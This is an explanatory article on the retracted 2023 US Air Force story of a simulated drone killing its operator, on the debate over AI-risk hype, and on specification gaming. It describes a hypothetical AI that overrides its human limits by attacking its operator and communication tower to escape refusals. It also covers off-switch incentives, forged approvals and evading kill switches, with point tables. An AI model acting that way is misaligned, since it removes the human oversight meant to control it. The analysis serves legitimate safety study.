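# The retracted Air Force drone story and the argument that AI risk is hype

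## What Colonel Hamilton said and what he took back

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its human operator in a simulated test because the operator kept it from scoring points. The story went viral on 1 June. The next day Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the drone came from a thought experiment, in which no system was trained and no software was run. Sceptics have since used the episode to argue that fear of AI is hype, while others answer that the scenario described a known fault of systems that learn from a score.

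Hamilton, whose call sign is "Cinco", was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and self-flying aircraft. Before that he had been an F-35 fighter test pilot and had run the Air Force's AI unit at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An audience had good reason to think he would know what the Air Force had tested. He spoke at the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. Just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates attended.

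### The story in two steps

The wording quoted around the world comes from the Society's own account of the summit, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), written by the editor and deputy editor of its magazine. Hamilton's remarks take up a few paragraphs near the end of a very long article, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

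In Hamilton's story, a drone must find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator makes the final decision on each strike. The drone earns points for destroying sites, and the operator sometimes says no, so the drone kills the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then teach the drone that killing the operator is bad and will lose it points, so it attacks the communication tower that carries the operator's orders to avoid receiving a refusal. Hamilton concluded that nobody can talk about AI and autonomy without talking about ethics.

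The story assumes reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, and a formula written by the designers scores the result with a number called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, the training software adjusts the system so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers do not tell the system how to earn the reward. Hamilton's "points" are reward in this sense, and an example with invented figures shows how his two steps follow from each other. Suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points and the operator forbids three strikes out of ten. A drone that obeys collects 70 points, while one that first kills the operator and then strikes all ten sites collects 100. If the trainers now subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that course yields only 50, less than obeying. But a drone that destroys the tower and then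 strikes all ten sites still collects 100, because there is no penalty for destroying the tower. This arithmetic shows that the story is coherent, but not that a real system would discover either strategy.

### Two days in June

Insider, the business news site, dated the talk to 24 May. The wider public heard of it a week later, when, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), snippets of the Society's report began to circulate on Twitter.

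The press picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. The most widely shared version was Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to fact-checkers at the British broadcaster Channel 4. Insider's story, which survives in a Reader Supported News reprint titled *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator*, relied on the same conference report. The Guardian (2023) wrote of "a virtual test staged by the US military". Fox News ran a headline about a simulated drone that kills its operator and then destroys the control tower. Defense News tried to reach Hamilton through his test wing that Thursday and was told he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times (2023). Vice also contacted the wing, got no immediate answer, and published its story.

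The corrections at the foot of the Vice article are the best record of when things happened next. At 8:37 that evening, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and added details to make clear that no actual person had died. At 12:55 a.m. on 2 June, they changed the story and headline again because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. At 7:30, they changed both again after the Royal Aeronautical Society issued a statement.

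Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek gave the service's denial first to Insider. She said the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton had meant his remarks as an anecdote, which others had "taken out of context".

Hamilton made his own retraction to the Society's magazine, which added a correction to the report on 2 June. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) preserves the text. In it he "admits he 'mis-spoke'", describes the rogue drone as a hypothetical thought experiment "from outside the military", and says the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He withdrew the claim that the event had happened but kept the warning, saying "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

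The timing helps explain how quickly the story spread. Earlier that week, leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, DefenseScoop asked several defence specialists what had gone wrong. One of them, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, thought that a year earlier the colonel's story might have interested only a few niche communities.

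### Test, simulation, war game, thought experiment

Much of the confusion came from the word "simulation", which people took in at least four ways.

Some people pictured a live test with a real aircraft and a real person at the controls. Hamilton never described one, and Channel 4 pointed out that nobody had suggested it. Vice added quotation marks on the first evening, which suggests that readers were getting that impression anyway. The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman admitted to some doubt in Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, writing that at first glance someone seemed to have died, either in fact or in a simulation. Ackerman suspected that the public had taken military jargon literally.

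Most newspapers took Colonel Hamilton to be describing a software simulation, in which programmers place an AI system in a computer model of the battlefield and record what it does. Nobody can get hurt, but the result is still an observation, because the system may do something its makers did not foresee. This reading made the story news. However, a simulated drone may also follow a script. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported a suggestion on social media that any such experiment was more likely a planned scenario, in which the drone was not choosing its own moves based on what had happened before.

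Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, first guessed that the story described a war game. DefenseScoop reported that he thought of a "BOGGSAT", service slang for a bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table, where officers talk through a "what if" and look for ways to prevent the bad ending. Military people can call this a simulation even when no computer is used.

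A thought experiment needs even less than a table discussion, since one person can do it alone. Shanahan treated the two as much the same, and as evidence they are, because in both a person decides what the drone does next. The operator's death in the scenario shows what a knowledgeable person considers likely, but it doesn't show how any trained system has behaved, which was the part of the story that had alarmed people.

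### The two official explanations

Stefanek and Hamilton agreed that no test had taken place, but Stefanek said the colonel's comments were "taken out of context", which puts the fault on the people who quoted him, and Hamilton said that he himself "mis-spoke". The printed words fit Hamilton's explanation better. He said "We were training it in simulation" and then "We trained the system", and he kept to the past tense and the first person plural as he described a failure, a repair and a second failure. Robinson and Bridgewater introduced the passage, in their own words, as "one simulated test", so the rest of the talk had not made it clear to them that the drone was imaginary.

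"Mis-spoke" doesn't explain much either. A slip of the tongue usually affects a word, and Hamilton told a whole story. Perhaps he told somebody else's hypothetical in the first person, as lecturers often do, and didn't make it clear enough that it was one. That would explain why he said "we". Scharre supposed something similar, that a colonel was making a point about AI safety in a way "that was not very precise". This is still a guess, and nothing in the official statements is as specific.

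The Air Force also seems to have started using the term "thought experiment" a little late. Stefanek's statement to Insider, as other outlets relayed it, contained the denial and the complaint about context. The sentence "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" appears in a fuller version that she gave to The War Zone, for *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, and to others. A press office that first checked whether the test existed and then heard from the colonel what he had meant would be a more ordinary explanation than one that was still making up its story, though the change could be read either way.

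The War Zone raised the possibility on 2 June, before its reporters had seen Hamilton's retraction, that a real simulation might have taken place after all. They wondered how much a Pentagon press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, perhaps one run entirely on computers. That was a fair question about Stefanek's denial, but it has much less force against Hamilton's because he commanded the test group at Eglin. Channel 4 acknowledged that it had no access to internal records, but concluded that the retraction and the denial together were strong evidence that the simulation never took place. That seems right, since the only witness withdrew his account and no other has come forward.

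Nobody has explained who "outside the military" devised the scenario. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), a fact-check by the British organisation Full Fact, noted that there were no further details of the thought experiment or its origin. Vice compared it with a civilian idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips because its only instruction is to make them, but the resemblance doesn't show who devised the scenario. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, an Air Force spokesperson replied only that the service had "quickly clarified" the statement.

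Hamilton has given interviews since. The introduction to *At Altitude* (Eddins), his interview with the Air Force's magazine, discusses the violent machines of popular culture but doesn't mention the London talk. On Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast, he was noticeably calmer than in London. He said that a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, and that AI is software that has to follow narrow rules set by humans. He has since retired from the Air Force and published a self-improvement book, *Unlocking the Last 20%* (Hamilton, 2026). *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots* (Davies), a podcast interview that also covers the book, has a segment of about eight minutes titled "Thought Exercise Presentation", but the published outline doesn't include a source for the drone story. As of December 2026, the scenario's author appears not to be publicly known.

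### How the correction fared

The correction came quickly for a viral story, about a day after the first headlines, and the larger outlets rewrote their pages. Fox News changed its headline, which is now *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*. Insider rewrote its article around the retraction, as OODA Loop's summary, *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning*, shows. The programmer Simon Willison, who had quoted the report on a blog on 1 June, added the correction directly under the quotation, where it remains (Willison, 2023).

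Fact-checkers responded within days, agreeing on the facts but choosing different labels. Tuquero (2023) rated the claim "False" in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed...*, a PolitiFact check of an Instagram video in which a YouTube commentator told the story as something that had happened. Reuters chose "Missing context" in *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) because an Air Force official really had told the story.

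Reuters also found that people kept posting the story after the clarification. One Instagram user asked, "Where were you when they took over?" Some of these posts showed Vice's original headline, without the quotation marks.

A volunteer tried to attach a correction to a Twitter post through Community Notes, which lets users write notes on misleading posts and shows a note publicly only if enough other users rate it helpful. In the draft, from 13:42 Universal Time on 2 June, the volunteer wrote, "No system was trained, no simulation was run." Birdwatch Archive (2023), an independent record of such notes, lists ten ratings and the status "needs more ratings", so people who saw the post probably never saw the note.

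Shanahan gave the press some credit for retracting the story quickly but thought "the damage was done". Later coverage was mixed. Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a long feature from the end of 2023, retold the episode correctly and added that many people, including reporters, had believed the first version. But Tom's Hardware amended only the text of *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* to say that the simulation never happened, and left the headline unchanged. OutKick's *AI Military Drone 'Kills' Human Operator During Test, Signals Major Issue* still opens with a drone that attacked the person controlling it "during a recent simulation".

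## The argument that the episode shows AI risk to be hype

Sceptics drew at least four conclusions from the retraction, and some moved from one to another within a single article. The mildest was that journalists believe too much of what they hear about AI. The writer Cory Doctorow argued that frightening stories about AI work as advertising for it. Other commentators argued that alarm about AI is itself harmful. A few went further and treated the false story as a reason to dismiss existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. These conclusions need different evidence, so a reader can accept the complaint about journalists without dismissing existential risk.

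### Credulous journalists

Critics of the press argue that outlets around the world printed an extraordinary claim from one conference report before anyone had confirmed it, though competent reporters confirm such claims first. They conclude that the press is credulous about AI and that readers should discount its stories on the subject.

A day after the news broke, Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* pointed out that Hamilton hadn't said what kind of simulation it was, which AI program had gone wrong, or whether the program belonged to a government project. A reporter could have noticed those gaps without calling the Pentagon. Gizmodo concluded that public talk about AI mixes fantasy, Silicon Valley publicity and real developments, and that most people can't tell which is which. Gizmodo itself speculated that the test might have happened after all and that the government was hiding it.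 It called this "frighteningly possible" but admitted that there was no evidence for it.

Lon Harris, in dot.LA's *The AI Killer Robots Are Here, According to Lazy Journalists*, blamed financial incentives. Investors were pouring cash into AI, so technologists had a reason to promote it, and articles about AI attracted search traffic, so publishers had a reason to run them. Harris's best example is a Fox News report on self-healing artificial skin from Stanford University, which opened with a warning that robots could soon wear such skin like the assassin in *The Terminator*. Harris also recalled that Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had complained in 2018 of a "misinformation epidemic" in AI coverage. Lipton was worried about inflated hopes, so his complaint applies to cheerful stories as much as frightening ones. Harris's article also wrongly names Hamilton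 as the author of the Royal Aeronautical Society's blog post, which two of the Society's editors wrote.

The facts mostly support the complaint. Vice published without waiting for an answer from Hamilton's test wing. Insider's reporters did ask the Air Force and got the denial, as Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* recounts. Journalists had some excuse, since a professional body had quoted a named officer describing his own service's work, which most newsrooms would treat as good sourcing. Poor checking is a reason to trust a newspaper's next AI story less, but it has no bearing on how AI systems behave.

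### Danger as a sales pitch

In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, an essay published on his blog Pluralistic on 4 June 2023, Doctorow asked why Hamilton had told the story and answered that it has a business model. He borrowed the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that repeats the exaggerated claims a technology's sellers make about its power.

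Doctorow models his argument on the case of Facebook, whose critics for years accused it of hacking people's "dopamine loops" to control their behaviour. He thinks the accusation had little science behind it and suited Facebook well, because a firm that can rob customers of their free will can charge advertisers a premium. It also drew attention away from what he believes made Facebook powerful, such as predatory pricing, buying up competitors and evading tax and labour law, which governments can deal with by enforcing ordinary laws. If Facebook's managers were "evil sorcerers", lawmakers would first have to devise measures against mind control, and the company could carry on in the meantime.

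He applied the same reasoning to AI. A drone that can work out that its operator stands between it and its targets is dangerous, but it is also very capable, and a buyer may suppose that engineers can remove the danger and keep the capability. If AI threatens the whole species, it must be powerful and therefore valuable. If the trouble is that AI systems work badly, and nobody should trust them to fly drones, decide bail or judge creditworthiness, then the companies lose their most lucrative markets and are left with low-margin work such as filler text for search engines. Doctorow saw a political benefit too. Fear of extinction lets big firms ask for licences that would shut out open-source competitors, and a Congress busy with robot overlords won't act on discriminatory hiring or spying. In outline:

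1. AI companies keep their high valuations only while investors believe that AI is powerful.
2. Stories of dangerous AI make it look powerful, even when the teller means them as warnings.
3. Therefore such stories serve the people who have money in AI, and this is why they spread.

Other critics have made similar arguments. Harris quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who said that doomsday scenarios all assume a technology so powerful that "you'd be a fool not to invest". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI firms with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He wrote that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas the tobacco companies sowed doubt. Vice, whose Motherboard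 desk ran the drone story, has also shown some sympathy. In *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an introduction to Vinsel's idea, Motherboard's staff described criti-hype as "something we're often fond of".

Doctorow conceded that systems trained on a score can misbehave, but objected to the power that Hamilton's story attributes to them. He listed reward hacking, also called "specification gaming", among the real faults of AI. The term means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. He wrote that Hamilton's tale is, on its face, "a standard story of how reward hacking can go wrong" and a pretty good argument against autonomous weapons. He also found it "pretty weird" that Hamilton would invent a story suggesting that his entire department should shut down.

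The business model fits Hamilton and the Air Force poorly. The Air Force buys weapons rather than selling them, and it denied the story within a day, when silence would have kept the publicity going. A drone that shoots its operator is also a poor advertisement. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) pointed out that such a drone would fail the review required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Hamilton was in charge of AI testing, so he could have had an interest in telling a story in which testing exposes a lethal fault, since it makes testers look necessary. But there is no evidence that he had this in mind, and the story led to a public retraction. DefenseScoop thought he was trying to show why any discussion of AI must include ethics.

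Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, gives some support to the premise that a malfunction can look like a talent. He called the imaginary drone "clearly a failure", but he also saw it as a step towards two abilities that Andrew Hill and Colonel Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College had proposed as benchmarks for autonomous weapons: finding new ways to fight when badly equipped for the task, and departing from orders to achieve a greater aim. His reaction is close to the one Doctorow predicted, although Wood had no product to promote.

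Even if a company profits from fear of AI, that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. Not everyone who warns about AI profits from doing so, either. The heads of the biggest AI companies signed that week's statement on extinction risk from AI, but so did hundreds of academics and researchers, as a Twitter user quoted in *AI #15* (Mowshowitz, 2023) pointed out. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter on AI and is himself worried about extinction.

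Doctorow's low opinion of the technology has not held up. He described AI as mostly good for spam, party tricks and marginal improvements to a few creative jobs, and self-driving cars as a fairy tale. Waymo was already expanding its driverless taxi service, as Mowshowitz's newsletter reported that same week, and his description of AI does not fit the leading systems of December 2026. This matters because criti-hype requires exaggeration. If the systems really are powerful, saying so is not hype, even though their makers may profit from it.

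### Alarm as a harm in itself

In *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, a Wired newsletter of 8 June, Will Knight (2023) found it hardly surprising that some imaginations were "running a little wild" given how much anxiety there was about AI. He asked whether this sort of science-fiction speculation was its own kind of AI safety risk.

Fear of AI could have helped the story spread by making people gullible. On this account, frightened people accept stories that match their fears, and many people were already frightened that week. Sandboxx reported that the story felt like "nothing short of vindication" to people who had long worried about military AI. The economist Tyler Cowen called its rapid spread a good sign of "motivated belief". This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked whether worried people believed the story more often than others did, and wide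 sharing is weak evidence of belief. Harris made that point about a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that circulated in late May, noting that most tweets about it were discussing the fact that it was fake.

Alarm about imaginary killer robots could also take attention from the real victims of present harms, the argument goes, because the press and lawmakers can follow only so many issues. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and others whom dot.LA cited would rather see coverage of misinformation, bias, non-consensual pornography, labour violations and copyright infringement. The argument is weak because it assumes that one concern crowds out the other. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been listening to elites discuss AI regulation behind the scenes, expected less than 20% of their effort to go to extinction or mass job loss. That was only his impression,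 but it suggests that those concerns were not crowding out others. Jess Whittlestone, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, thought both camps could campaign together for a great deal, above all stronger oversight of AI companies.

The drone story itself drew attention to a present issue. According to Wood, critics of autonomous weapons used it to point out their dangers, and after the retraction they said it still showed an urgent need for international law. Wood thought they had slightly missed the point, because Hamilton's drone was under human control and the problem was how it responded to that control.

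Wood's own concern was that alarm over bad test results penalises developers who test honestly. In February 2007 a software fault caused six F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. They got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood argued that if every such discovery brought demands to cancel the aircraft, developers would make just as many mistakes but disclose fewer of them. This is a good reason not to panic over a bad test result, and it depends on tests being able to find real faults. Wood said explicitly that testers must look for dangerous and unexpected behaviour by AI systems, and that such behaviour is no "science fiction horror story".

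### From one false story to the whole case

The strongest sceptical claim is that the collapse of the drone story discredits the whole idea of existential risk from AI. Harris came close to this claim by moving from the false story to AI apocalypse claims in general, which the article places "entirely in the realm of science fiction". Legal Insurrection's *U.S. Air Force Shoots Down Story that AI Drone 'Killed its Operator'* ended similarly, saying that Skynet remains fiction and that the only current hazard from AI seemed to be bad political ads. Neither article explains how the false story would support such a broad conclusion, and Harris also relied on Bender and Whittaker. Made explicit, the argument would be that the drone story was the main evidence for existential risk, that it was false, and that a case which depends on false evidence should not be believed.

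But the case for AI risk did not depend on the drone story. The extinction statement appeared before the story went viral, so its signatories could hardly have relied on it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the statement, discussed it in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He did not expect extinction but thought the risk worth taking seriously without panic. Bostrom's paperclip argument, which Tom's Hardware printed beside Hamilton's words, is older still. In it, the machine has a reason to get rid of humans because they might switch it off.

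Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses an existential risk, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that a simulated drone killed its operator, and judges such a result twice as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Her odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. When the colonel withdraws the story, she should return to 10%. She should go lower only if false stories of this kind are more likely when the risk isn't real.

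A sceptic could use that exception to argue that worried people pass around invented examples because they have no real ones. This is a better argument, but there are real examples, at least of the fault that Hamilton described. During the Twitter discussion, Johnathan Mannhart found a list of real cases of specification gaming that the researcher Victoria Krakovna had compiled. Whether such cases are evidence of extinction risk is a separate question. A Twitter user called SHL0MS made the more modest point that the colonel's story was no evidence for existential risk, "which some people are claiming it is". That is correct, but the retraction isn't evidence against the risk either.

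More recent sceptics appear not to rely on the drone story. Emily Bender's *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025) criticises "AI 2027", a scenario published online, and a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing for the technology site Techdirt, criticised a documentary called *The AI Doc* and a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. Weiss-Blatt objects that their claims rest on speculation. This is a more serious challenge than the one based on the drone story, because it concerns arguments that people worried about AI do make.

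### How worried people handled the story

Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky, two of the people most worried about AI, both wanted confirmation of the story, though they should have been among the easiest to fool if alarm makes people gullible. Mowshowitz's newsletter is the fullest account of how the people most worried about AI reacted. He saw the story just before publishing the previous week's issue and left it out, telling his Twitter followers that he wanted to confirm the details because it was "too perfect an illustration of the problem".

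According to Mowshowitz, almost everyone recognised the original version as too good to be true, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some thought the event was impossible. Others thought it was possible but mislabelled, or suspected that someone had engineered the scenario to produce this result or had accidentally rewarded the attack. A few believed all of it, including Vice, the financial site Zero Hedge and Rowan Cheung, who writes an AI newsletter.

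Many of the doubters, including Mowshowitz, then assumed that there had been a real but contrived simulation, since the alternative was that an Air Force colonel had told an outright lie, which nobody was alleging. On this assumption, the economist Adam Ozimek took the story as good news because it meant the military was planning for such failures. Mowshowitz gives Cowen as another example, for quoting a comment by Edouard Harris, but the comment doesn't fit because Harris described a prepared story "as opposed to an actual simulation" and added that no machine-learning models had been trained. Harris was right, and his account was closer to the truth than Mowshowitz's guess.

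He concluded that finding one thing wrong with a story can make people less careful about the rest, and that someone who thinks they "know what the catch is" should still consider that the whole thing might be made up. He admitted that he had underestimated the chance of this, though he also thought it would have been wrong to be sure there was no simulation. He graded the general performance "needs improvement".

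Mowshowitz was harder on Hamilton. He wrote that someone who doesn't want people to think he is training a system and running simulations shouldn't explicitly say so over and over. He had "a very hard time pretending this is 'misspeaking' and not lying", but conceded that a lie made little strategic sense. That concession weakens the accusation a good deal, and so does the chance that Hamilton was only retelling someone else's hypothetical.

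The charge that the alarmists were the credulous ones is only partly right. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky were more careful than several newsrooms, and none of the believers Mowshowitz names campaigns against extinction risk from AI. But he was describing his own circle, he declined to name some of the people who were fooled, and many of the careful ones still believed in a simulation that never took place. He also said that people who had correctly called the story fake needed to fix their reasoning, because the details they had objected to were, in his view, entirely plausible.

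## Whether a drone trained on points could turn on its operator

Several people who accepted that the event never happened still thought the hypothetical was sound. Hamilton called it "a plausible outcome" even as he retracted the story, and Doctorow conceded that reward hacking is a real fault. In Forever Wars, Spencer Ackerman argued that the Air Force's denial missed the point, because the military's own research and buying plans were leading towards such an outcome. Pentagon policy relies on a "human in the loop", a person who decides whether to use lethal force, but Ackerman called this "window dressing" if the machine can remove that person. He also noted that the imaginary drone had used good tactics, because forces that attack air defences usually disrupt communications before they bomb, and the drone did this to its own side.

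Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that she was glad people like Hamilton worried about such scenarios. She connected the story to the "alignment problem", the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, wrote that the department was thinking through safety problems before even reaching the simulation stage, and that this should increase confidence in the department. He had helped revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so he was not a neutral judge. Neither said how likely the scenario was, and an improbable scenario can still be worth preparing for. Whether this one is plausible depends on how AI systems learn when they are trained on a score.

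### Specification gaming and the removal of an overseer

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It compares this to a student who copies another's homework and gets the mark without learning the material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition, credited to Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, which measures what the designers want. The designers in Hamilton's story wanted a drone that destroyed the approved missile sites and left its own side alone, but they gave it points for every site it destroyed.

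*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes designers can make, a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, though it acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy. Hamilton's drone has both problems, because forbidden sites still earn points and nothing stops it from aiming at friendly targets.

The drone in the story could kill its operator without malice, because it loses no points for the operator's death. Dharna and colleagues similarly point out that agents that gamed the score of a computer game did not know that anyone disapproved. Specification gaming also differs from a malfunction. A system that games its score has learned exactly as its designers built it to learn, whereas the F-22s that lost their navigation at the date line had faulty software. Krakovna and colleagues blame the description of the task, not the learning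 algorithm. Ackerman blurred this difference when he compared Hamilton's problem to self-driving cars that brake while changing lanes, which sounds more like a malfunction.

A system might remove its overseer even if its goal is well chosen, so this problem is separate from specification gaming. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stephen Omohundro's argument that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, a subgoal that a system needs to achieve its main one. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By this argument, a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch even if its makers had specified the task perfectly. Specification gaming often involves no overseer. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible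 clutter and hides things under the tables. Hamilton's story combines the two problems, because a badly chosen score rewards the drone for destroying forbidden sites, and killing the operator is a means of getting to them.

### Ten sites and four refusals

The drone's score depends on how the operator controls the weapon. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids strikes on four of them. In one design the drone fires unless the operator forbids it, and in the other it fires only after the operator approves. The table gives the drone's score in each case, assuming it attacks the operator or the tower before it strikes any sites.

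| What the drone does | Fires unless forbidden | Fires only with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty | 100 | 0 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 30 | 70 | −30 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower, no penalty | 100 | 0 |

In the first design, a penalty for killing the operator deters the drone only if it exceeds the 40 points the forbidden sites are worth, and the drone can still avoid the penalty by destroying the tower instead. A fixed penalty also deters less as the operator forbids more sites. If the operator forbids six, obeying earns 40 points, while killing the operator earns 50 even after the larger penalty.

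Giving no points for forbidden sites wouldn't work in the first design either, because if the drone killed the operator, no sites would be forbidden and all ten would count. Giving points only for sites the operator has approved would work against this attack, since a drone without an operator would earn nothing. But the drone might still gain by misleading the operator into approving more strikes.

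Hamilton's story also works only if the operator's refusal stops the drone from firing. If the drone could fire anyway, it could ignore the operator and collect all 100 points without killing anyone.

The conference report says that the human gave the "final go/no go", which could mean either that the drone needed approval to fire or that the operator could veto a strike. Hamilton's own words are also ambiguous. He said that the operator "would say yes", which sounds like approval, but also that the operator would sometimes tell the drone not to fire, which sounds like a veto. Destroying the operator's communication tower makes sense only with a veto, because a drone that needs a "yes" gains nothing by cutting itself off from the person who gives it. A veto is therefore the more charitable reading. But The War Zone pointed out that US policy keeps a human in decisions about lethal force,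 and asked whether a drone that needed human input had been able to rewrite its own parameters. If the drone needed approval, it would have had to do something of that sort, such as forge an approval or alter its software, which is much harder than hitting a tower with a missile.

### What the drone would need

A drone trained on points could turn on its operator only if the operator were part of its environment, it had an action that could remove the operator, and doing so would end the refusals. The drone would also have to either come across the attack by chance during training or have enough information to plan it.

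One objection is that a simulated drone can do only what its programmers allow, which might not include attacking its operator. A simple simulator might let the drone choose only among the missile sites on a list, and the operator might be a line of code that returns "yes" or "no", with no location to hit. This is a good objection to the story as a report of a particular test, since programmers would have had to build a vulnerable operator into the simulation. But they would not have had to write an "attack the operator" command. If the drone can fire at any coordinates and the operator has a position on the map, the attack is already possible. Dharna and colleagues warn that designers often leave limits unstated because people would respect them anyway, while an AI agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented".

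The objection is also weaker outside a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent in the real world, unlike one in a sealed simulation, can affect the specification of its task, because the specification exists physically on a computer or in somebody's head. A real drone is in the same physical world as its operator and the radio tower. Still, if it learned everything in a simulator without them, it would not have learned there that attacking them earns points.

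Paul Scharre questioned how a drone would learn to turn on its operator. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things, but that this is rarely a matter of "some higher-level understanding and then turning on its controller". More often, he said, they take directions literally or find ways to exploit their reward. His favourite example was a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. He still called Hamilton's scenario a good thought experiment.

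Scharre's description fits specification gaming well, and it counts against Hamilton's phrase "the system started realizing". But an agent can learn the attack without realising anything or having any concept of an operator. Early in training it acts more or less at random. Suppose one attempt in a thousand includes a shot that hits the operator's post. In 100,000 attempts this would happen about 100 times, usually followed by a higher score than normal, and the training software would make such shots more common. If the attack instead took five particular choices in a row, each with a one-in-twenty chance, it would happen by luck about once in 3.2 million attempts, and training might well end before the drone found it.

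A drone that planned to attack its operator would not need luck, but it would have to represent that the refusals it receives come from a person, know where that person is, and predict that the refusals will stop if the person dies. In 2023, a controller trained only on sensor readings and points would probably have lacked most of this knowledge. A system built on a language model could have learned much of it from its training text. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes such models game their specifications more often. It is more believable that the kind of drone Hamilton's audience would have imagined would hit its operator by luck than by planning.

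Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first took the story for a war game, did not think it could have happened as described. He said that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". That may be true, but a review can only keep a dangerous drone out of service. It doesn't stop training from producing one, and there would be nothing to catch if training never did. The reviewers would also need a test in which the drone could attack its operator, because tests in a simulator with an invulnerable operator would not reveal this fault. Probasco's first reaction to the story, "this is why we test", seems more accurate.

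The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making the attack impossible, for instance with a geofence, a software boundary inside which the weapon will not fire. This engineering criticism is sound, because a drone trained with a penalty will still kill its operator if it gains more points than it loses, whereas a working block removes the option. But blocks have the same weakness as penalties if the designers have to list everything that needs protection. A geofence around the operator leaves the tower exposed, and one around both may leave out a relay aircraft. Requiring approval for every shot avoids the need for a list, as long as the drone can't bypass this requirement. The War Zone also suggested a remote kill switch, which would help only if the drone had not learned to prevent its use.

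### Which agents learn to avoid interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how a learning agent responds when people keep stopping it. They assumed that the designers had chosen the reward correctly, which separates the problem of human interruption from specification gaming. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets nothing. Working outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have the boxes brought in.

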